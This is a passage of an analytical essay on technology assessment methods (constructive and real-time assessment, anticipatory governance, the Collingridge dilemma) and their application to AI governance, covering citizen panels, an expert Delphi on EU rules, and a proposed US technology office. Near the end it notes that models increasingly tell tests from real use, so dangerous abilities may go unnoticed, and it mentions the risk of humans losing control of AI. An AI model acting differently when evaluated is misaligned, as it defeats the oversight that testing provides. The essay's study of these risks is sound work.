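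Van Merkerk held four such workshops, with 90 percent attendance, and interviewed the participants again two months later. About 85 percent would now change their scenario, at least in its details, and 75 percent said they took more people or factors into account in their work. About half thought differently about whom to collaborate with. But almost nobody had done anything new. One scientist had gone home full of plans to change his research but had not carried them out. A few participants had arranged meetings or developed an idea inside their own organisation, but none of the new activity linked the technology's developers with outsiders such as doctors or insurers, the connection CTA was meant to create.

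Van Merkerk plausibly explains that daily constraints return once people are back at work, and that researchers can change direction only when a new project begins. More than a year later, a professor who had taken part said that a company spun off from his group was working with a health insurer, although this was not a direct result of the workshops. Van Merkerk concludes that the exercise at least partly gets around Collingridge's dilemma, but this goes further than his evidence. He evaluated his own method through what participants told him, without a comparison group, and found a change in how people thought about the chips but not in the chips themselves.

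He also varied the workshops to learn how best to run them. Two included only developers and two were mixed. In two, participants presented their scenarios, and in the others they chose from the list of issues. Presenting a scenario tended to put its author on the defensive. Mixed groups were more efficient because when someone asked what an insurer would think, an insurer was there to answer. Van Merkerk prefers a mixed group that chooses its issues, but he tried each combination only once.

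### Real-time assessment and the floating crystals

Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work with laboratory researchers from the start. The United States already funded studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of big research programmes such as the Human Genome Project, but the results seldom influenced decisions about the science. Real-time technology assessment (RTTA) was meant to bring such findings into those decisions.

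Real-time technology assessment differs from constructive technology assessment (CTA) in three stated ways. First, it uses opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios rather than experiments with new technologies, because it takes place while researchers are still creating the underlying knowledge. This is a limitation, since a focus group can reveal what people think of a technology but not how it will behave in use. Second, it tracks how knowledge, perceptions and values change over time, through surveys and media analysis. Third, it combines the mapping and dialogue of CTA with historical cases and scenarios of the future.

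RTTA has four linked components, which run at the same time. One of the paper's examples, artificial zeolites, helps to explain them. Chemists were exploring these crystals, which have tiny pores that a designer could shape to trap a particular pollutant. In principle, people could release the crystals into dirty air, where they would float and clean it, but people would also breathe them in.

The first component is the study of analogous cases to see how society responded to similar innovations. For the crystals, a team might study asbestos, another useful mineral that people inhaled. Guston and Sarewitz warn against simple extrapolation and use past cases only to suggest what to look for. The second is research programme mapping, which uses publications and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what. The team would learn who was working on zeolites and how close they were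 to an application.

The third component, communication and early warning, tracks media coverage and public attitudes, including fear. Researchers could learn early that people were worried about inhaling the crystals, and which groups felt they had a stake. Guston and Sarewitz hope to find such "showstoppers" before the technology is developed. The fourth, technology assessment and choice, brings laboratory researchers and lay people together to consider possible effects and what to do about them.

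The fourth component also contains a test of whether the programme works. Suppose the first scenario, S, is that a city releases the crystals over its busiest roads. The test would then run as follows:

1. Social scientists write S with a laboratory that the mapping has identified.
2. The laboratory's researchers meet lay people, and together they develop alternatives. In S′, factories keep the crystals inside chimney filters. In S″, chemists design crystals that break down harmlessly in the lungs.
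3. The researchers discuss S′ and S″ with colleagues, and may choose different research questions or applications. The lay participants learn about the science.
4. Both groups record what they are doing and thinking in interviews, surveys or diaries.
5. The project documents whether S′ or S″ emerges instead of S.

The hypothesis is that these discussions will lead researchers to make choices that increase the desirable effects and reduce the undesirable ones. Checking whether the research changed is a better test than asking people whether they enjoyed a workshop. But the chemists might turn to chimney filters because a grant ran out or an experiment failed. The diaries would help to rule out these explanations, and comparing the laboratory with a similar one that had no discussions would help more. The test can show that the laboratory chose S′ over S, but not that S′ is better for society.

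### Anticipatory governance at Arizona State University

In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that the development of technology is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". By 2008, Guston and other colleagues had named their programme "anticipatory governance". This was mostly a change in how the phrase was defined. In 2002 it implied predicting a technology's effects and acting on the prediction. Sarewitz (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, rejects that idea as futile and uses the term for an institution's capacity to reflect on its choices as it makes them.

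Anticipatory governance has three parts. Foresight produces several plausible scenarios, engagement gets the public to discuss them, and integration brings the scenarios and discussions into the laboratory. Integration most clearly distinguishes anticipatory governance from a consensus conference, whose report a scientist can easily ignore. The reasoning behind anticipatory governance was already in the 2002 paper, which compared technology policy to preparing for hurricanes. Nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage.

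The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, funded by the National Science Foundation, became the main test site. Its staff needed much of the first two years to build networks and trust with the laboratories. Social scientists and nanotechnology researchers taught together, shared graduate students and held scenario workshops. The centre also organised the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum, where participants grew more worried about human enhancement. Sarewitz considers the forum a success because people learned to hold conflicting views of a technology, but he expects some scientists to oppose such exercises for the same reason.

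Sarewitz reports that the laboratories were facing questions such as which of several suitable molecules is least harmful to the environment, and whether a device to enhance the brain should be implanted or worn. Researchers could make these choices differently, but he gives no example of a laboratory that did. As the centre entered its fifth full year, he still described its effects on scientists' values and choices as hypotheses under test. He also warns that it will always be difficult to trace a social outcome back to one decision in a laboratory. He is probably right, so it may be impossible to confirm the programme's largest claim, that reflection leads to more socially beneficial technology.

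Sarewitz proposed that all major public programmes in transformative research include something like real-time technology assessment (RTTA), perhaps funded by 2 percent of research spending. The Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA) had once recommended spending at least 1 percent of Dutch technology subsidies on a similar purpose. Sarewitz argues that oversight on this scale is feasible because thousands of American review boards already approve research on human subjects. Unlike RTTA, however, those boards can stop a study that breaks the rules. Sarewitz says RTTA is not meant to tell researchers what to do.

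### Unequal power and absent publics

This reliance on persuasion matters because the participants in a CTA dialogue are seldom equals. Developers know the technology, control the budget and can leave the dialogue. In the Dutch sustainable technology programme, Schot found that most projects included no users or citizens, partly because the managers needed to attract businesses, the only source of lasting funds. When the government opened the planning of a new Rotterdam harbour to the public in 1996, many senior officials and industry representatives held back their comments until the open discussions were over. Seventy-one percent of the participants surveyed said citizens had little influence on the outcome.

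One reply is that a neutral organiser can make the discussion fairer. Van Merkerk thinks academics and public agencies suit this role because they have no stake in the result, and his computer system gave everyone the same number of votes. But equal votes do not help people who were not invited, and the Utrecht group had doctors and an insurer but no patients' organisation. This may be one reason why privacy got no votes. Participants also had only three votes each, so they might have cared about privacy but ranked other issues higher.

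Schot concedes that democracy was never a prominent goal of CTA, though he expects that broadening the design process will make technology more democratic. He regards his criteria for good design as complementary to the usual criteria for democratic participation. That seems right, and it implies that an exercise can meet one set and fail the other. In the harbour project, the harbour still went ahead, but some of the plans changed. The final decision included studies of whether to move polluting activities elsewhere, which Schot says would never have happened without the open process.

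Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that it is also hard to involve more citizens when a technology barely exists, because nobody knows who will gain or lose from it and most people have no reason to spend a weekend discussing it. Public concern about nuclear power and genetically modified food grew only after the products had reached the market. They suggest starting with technologies that raise issues similar to those in existing controversies, as the zeolites do with air pollution, and paying people to take part where necessary.

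Paying people gets them to attend but does not give them anything to say. Choosing familiar controversies does, but it works least well for the most novel technologies, where early assessment would be most valuable. The 2008 forum is some evidence that people can discuss unfamiliar technologies, since its participants formed definite views about enhancements that mostly did not exist. But those views might change once people had used the technology, and this possibility is central to a more fundamental objection.

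### Does responsible innovation need knowledge of the future?

Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, doubts that it does. He accepts that people should prepare for accidents. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant because aircraft have crashed before and nuclear plants exist. People can also reasonably plan for rising sea levels, which continue a trend already under way. In both cases, people anticipate events in the world as they know it.

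Nordmann objects to treating a radically different world in the same way. His example is a machine that reads minds. To anticipate its effects on privacy, an ethicist would have to know about scientific breakthroughs that have not happened and how society will have changed by then. People who grew up with the machine might not value privacy as people do now, so judging it on their behalf would be paternalistic. He also thinks that such exercises distract and encourage an illusion of control over history. Fracking, an old idea, surprised policy makers who expected new science to determine the future of energy.

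Nordmann wants people to keep imagining other worlds, but to ask whether a proposed world is desirable without treating it as a forecast. They can then reject a promoter's vision without first arguing about whether it is likely. He does not object to real-time assessment that monitors consequences as they appear and draws on history.

Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann says that he and Guston share political values but disagree about freedom. In his account, Guston thinks people exercise their freedom when they speculate about the future, while Nordmann thinks that by speculating they concede that the technology is coming and that they can only adapt. The charge of paternalism is the weaker part of Nordmann's case. Today's decisions about research will affect later generations whether or not anyone thinks about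 them, and declining to judge a technology does not make those generations any freer.

Nordmann's warning about knowledge is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some scenarios much more than to others. Chemists can ask whether a floating crystal will damage the lungs without a theory of future society, because people already breathe in dust and toxicologists know how to study it. It is much harder to predict how a city would live with permanently engineered air. A technology can also move from the first kind of question to the second in small steps, from a flask to a chimney filter to the open air. Nordmann's distinction gives little help in deciding at which step anticipation stops being useful.

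## How these methods have been applied to artificial intelligence

Writers on AI governance often cite the Collingridge dilemma, but few have used the assessment methods that scholars developed in response to it. Other recent arguments about AI resemble Collingridge's without drawing on him. Collingridge also offered a remedy, and people who arrive at the problem independently may choose a different remedy.

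### The Collingridge dilemma in arguments about AI

Some writers cite the dilemma as a reason to act early. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for measuring how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, argues that governments should build the necessary institutions now, while AI designs and the rules around them are still easy to change. But the dilemma is also that little is known at this early stage. If nobody knows whether AI systems can be sentient, nobody knows exactly what rules they would need. The argument therefore supports building general capacities, such as flexible institutions, more than it supports passing specific laws.

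Others use the dilemma to argue for adaptable rules. Eguiluz and colleagues point out that Collingridge did not think the problem insurmountable, and they credit him with favouring governance that adapts to new evidence. This is closer to his view than most citations are. Still, his main advice was to choose technologies whose errors are easy to correct, and adaptable rules do not make an inflexible technology easier to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology, but explains the dilemma without mentioning Collingridge's remedy.

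*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security commentary from when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, gives the clearest account in the AI literature of Collingridge's remedy. It argues that most states concentrate on predicting and averting harms, whereas Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible. It also raises the objection that his approach may mean acting only after the harm is done.

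The objection applies to some decisions about AI more than others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. Collingridge's remedy therefore seems to favour hosted models, though customers who build their business on one company's model may find it hard to stop using it.

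### The evidence dilemma and the closing window

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

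Collingridge's dilemma concerns technology becoming entrenched, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that a bad policy might become entrenched. Legislators can address the policy problem by writing rules that are easy to repeal, but this will not help if firms and public services already depend on the technology.

Bengio and colleagues respond by summarising the evidence without recommending policies, much as OTA did. Other writers disagree about how much evidence a government should demand. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an article whose seventeen authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and replies that requiring evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to collect. The two positions are close, since a measure such as a duty to report accidents commits a government to little and produces evidence for or against stronger rules.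 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats gathering evidence as a complement to other measures, such as incentives for companies to buy insurance.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public agencies act on the best available evidence, state what is uncertain, monitor the results and revise their controls. This resembles Collingridge's advice, applied to policies instead of technologies. The approach works less well for the possibility that humans lose control of AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that preparing for this would take a great deal of advance work if the risk is real, but much of the expense would be wasted if the risk never materialised. If people did lose control, they also could not use what they learned to correct the mistake.

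In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

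| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot track or monitor AI chips | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on training stop working | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers create or release dangerous models | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint becomes politically unworkable | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Better algorithms are one of the developments that nobody could reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. At the slowest rate, it would take about 123 chips after four years (10,000 divided by 3⁴). At the fastest, the number of chips needed would fall to 123 in about 13 months. Inspectors are much more likely to find 10,000 chips than 123.

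Barnett argues that governments should act early to keep their options open, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Collingridge reasoned in much the same way, although Barnett does not cite him. They would disagree about the means, since Collingridge favoured small, dispersed units, whereas Barnett wants AI chips to stay in a few large data centres, and their production with a few suppliers, so that governments can monitor them. The features that make a technology easy to stop can differ from those that make its errors easy to correct. Nuclear power's safety record gives Barnett's approach some support, because it owes something to the small number of competent operators.

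Barnett describes the cost of these measures as relatively small. That may be true of tracking chips, but restricting small buyers' purchases of them would make those buyers more dependent on large cloud companies. Croy's objection to Collingridge also applies here, since it is hard to say how much an option is worth without knowing how likely anyone is to need it. Barnett's case is strongest if the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of needing the option would justify the measures.

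### A survey of experts on European AI rules

Anticipatory governance is the effort to build the capacity to manage a technology early. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) explicitly used it in *Governing rapid technological change* to frame a policy Delphi on the EU's rules for AI. A Delphi surveys experts in several rounds, usually with feedback between rounds so that they can reconsider their answers. A policy Delphi aims to bring out disagreements and options instead of seeking a consensus, as a traditional Delphi does.

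In April 2024 the team invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. They judged how likely and how desirable various developments were, and ranked risks and priorities. Nineteen answered the second, which focused on particular policies.

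| Statement in the first round | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years, AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 81% | 0% |
| In the next few years, safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 9% | 48% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies and workers abroad | 19% | 5% |

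The experts also wanted more citizen participation but doubted it would happen, and when they had to rank their priorities, they put it last. One wrote that it was even more important to define the mechanisms that citizens' views would feed into.

In the second round, 84 percent of the experts rated resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important for keeping the AI Act up to date, compared with 61 percent for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50 percent for regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out products under a regulator's supervision. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the EU has relied too much on clever drafting and too little on enforcement. Eighty percent of the experts opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

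With so few respondents, one person's answer can change a result by about five percentage points. The second round also had only one panel member from industry, so the panel was unlikely to defend self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but think it matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. This argument is only partly convincing, since a company can want clear rules without wanting a well-funded agency to enforce them.

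The exercise was also closer to two linked surveys than to a traditional Delphi, because the team did not send back the detailed first-round results and seven of the 19 second-round participants were new. The exercise covered only the foresight part of anticipatory governance, without involving the public or working with AI developers. Ojanen and colleagues report no decision that it influenced.

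### Citizen panels on AI

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions can revise their decisions about AI, offers a useful test for citizen panels. An institution passes if a well-supported challenge can reach someone who has the power to change practice and must give a reasoned response. A panel fails if it raises awareness but never reaches the people who control contracts or deployment. To show that a panel succeeded, an evaluator would have to trace a particular concern to a response from an identifiable decision-maker.

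In November 2025 EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of these volunteers in a draw weighted by age, sex, education and political views. The draw corrected a surplus of graduates but could not correct for the small share of invitees, 2.5 percent, who were willing to attend.

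The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person.

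Another proposal called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. An EPFL professor who helped to organise the assembly had also given its introductory lecture. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed if a viewpoint had been left out. On average, they left with a more favourable view of AI, whereas the Americans in the 2008 forum on human enhancement had grown more worried. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so the choice of material may have changed participants' views more than the discussions did.

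The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a "working basis" for later debate and reports no decision that changed because of them. Its report came out three months after the assembly. That was too soon to set up a new federal office, but an authority could have promised a response by then.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, asked a citizen jury of Brussels residents how an AI system that did not yet exist should ration electricity during a shortage. The organisers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first day-long session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, wrote stories about the future, and had to choose which of two fictional households should get power first.

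They produced seven principles. The system should guarantee everyone's basic needs, favour the disadvantaged, and cut nobody off without checking their situation. It should also exclude discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible, be open to audit, and take account of users' objections. These demands are reasonable, but some of them conflict. For instance, favouring a household with a sick child requires collecting data about the child's health. The principles do not specify how much of the household's privacy to give up for this, and a jury could have helped with that kind of value judgement.

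Pop Stefanija and Heyman are frank about the problems with their jury. They had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained that this was the process's main bias. The jurors also kept asking what data the system would use, which the researchers could not answer because it had not been designed. They admit that the result resembled the abstract lists of principles that experts write. The jury produced no policy recommendations, and the researchers report no change to a real system.

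Pop Stefanija and Heyman describe the jury as technology assessment before development. Like constructive technology assessment (CTA), it aims to influence design, but they do not present it as CTA. Explicit uses of CTA or real-time technology assessment (RTTA) on AI appear to be rare. Earlier citizen juries discussed biometrics, data sharing in medicine and whether an AI system should be accurate or explainable, but Pop Stefanija and Heyman think theirs may be the only one about a particular AI technology under development.

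### The bill for a Congressional Office of Technology

Neither panel had a decision-maker committed to using its results. In the United States, four Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to create a Congressional Office of Technology, an assessment office that would work directly for legislators. In the sponsors' announcement, Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Bill Foster argues that AI has made forward-looking, non-partisan advice more important than ever.

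*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) explains that the new office would report on emerging trends in science and technology and answer questions within two weeks. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. It would coordinate with the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* adds that the office would carry out longer assessments, as OTA did.

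The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint that OTA was too slow. But in two weeks an office can do little more than summarise what experts already know. The Congressional Research Service also supplies quick information, so critics could again accuse the office of duplication. Staff on one-year leave would bring recent knowledge of AI, but their year would end before they could finish a study of OTA's usual length. Those from industry might also have to assess companies they planned to return to.

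The bill sets no budget. Supporters most recently requested $6 million, less than a third of what OTA received in fiscal 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. When Will reported on the bill on 2 November, Congress had about two months left to pass it, and similar bills in earlier Congresses had not advanced.

Passing the bill might not be enough. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues that OTA closed because too few members used it. OTA had earned members' trust, but that took most of a decade. By 1977 the founding director and the board's Republican vice-chair had resigned, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board later became less involved in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw its disputed paper on missile defence, and by 1988 a news agency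 had called it a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. Goldman concludes that OTA became credible and legitimate but never relevant enough to members' daily work.

Low demand cannot fully explain OTA's closure, since the Republicans had promised to cut government, but Goldman's argument helps explain why OTA had too few defenders. Formal requests came mainly from committee chairs, so an ordinary member could spend years in Congress without commissioning a study. If the new office also takes questions from ordinary members, quick answers could give more of them a reason to keep it.

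### What carries over to AI

The speed of AI development causes the most problems for methods that describe what a technology can do. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models have since well surpassed that. A two-year study would therefore describe systems that few people still used. Testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

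Findings about values should last longer. The Swiss participants wanted people to remain free not to use AI, and a new model does not make that wish obsolete. But the members of the Brussels jury could not turn their values into precise advice without knowing how the system would work. A permanent panel that met whenever an important model came out might do better than a single assembly, though it would cost more and its members might gradually stop thinking like laypeople.

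General-purpose AI systems make it hard to set the scope of an assessment. The Danish organisers of consensus conferences looked for topics of intermediate breadth, but the Swiss assembly considered AI as a whole, and its proposals ranged from cybercrime to theatre. CTA has a similar difficulty because it requires designers to examine their assumptions about who will use a product and how, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know most of its uses. A hospital that adapts the model for its patients knows much more about how it will be used, so CTA would probably work better there, even though the hospital cannot change how the developer trained the model.

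Private control is the greatest obstacle to moving assessment into the laboratory. Just Security reports that academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that a few companies now make many of the decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, although states keep considerable power over markets and infrastructure. Public research money funded the Arizona programme. Sarewitz proposed setting aside a share of such money for real-time assessment, but this would not apply to a laboratory that pays for its own research.

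Governments could require access instead. Barnett recommends that governments make AI companies report their systems' capabilities and any incidents, and suggests outside audits and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. This would give assessors facts that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But real-time technology assessment relies on researchers discussing their doubts openly with social scientists, and researchers may be less open if an inspector could use what they say to stop their work.
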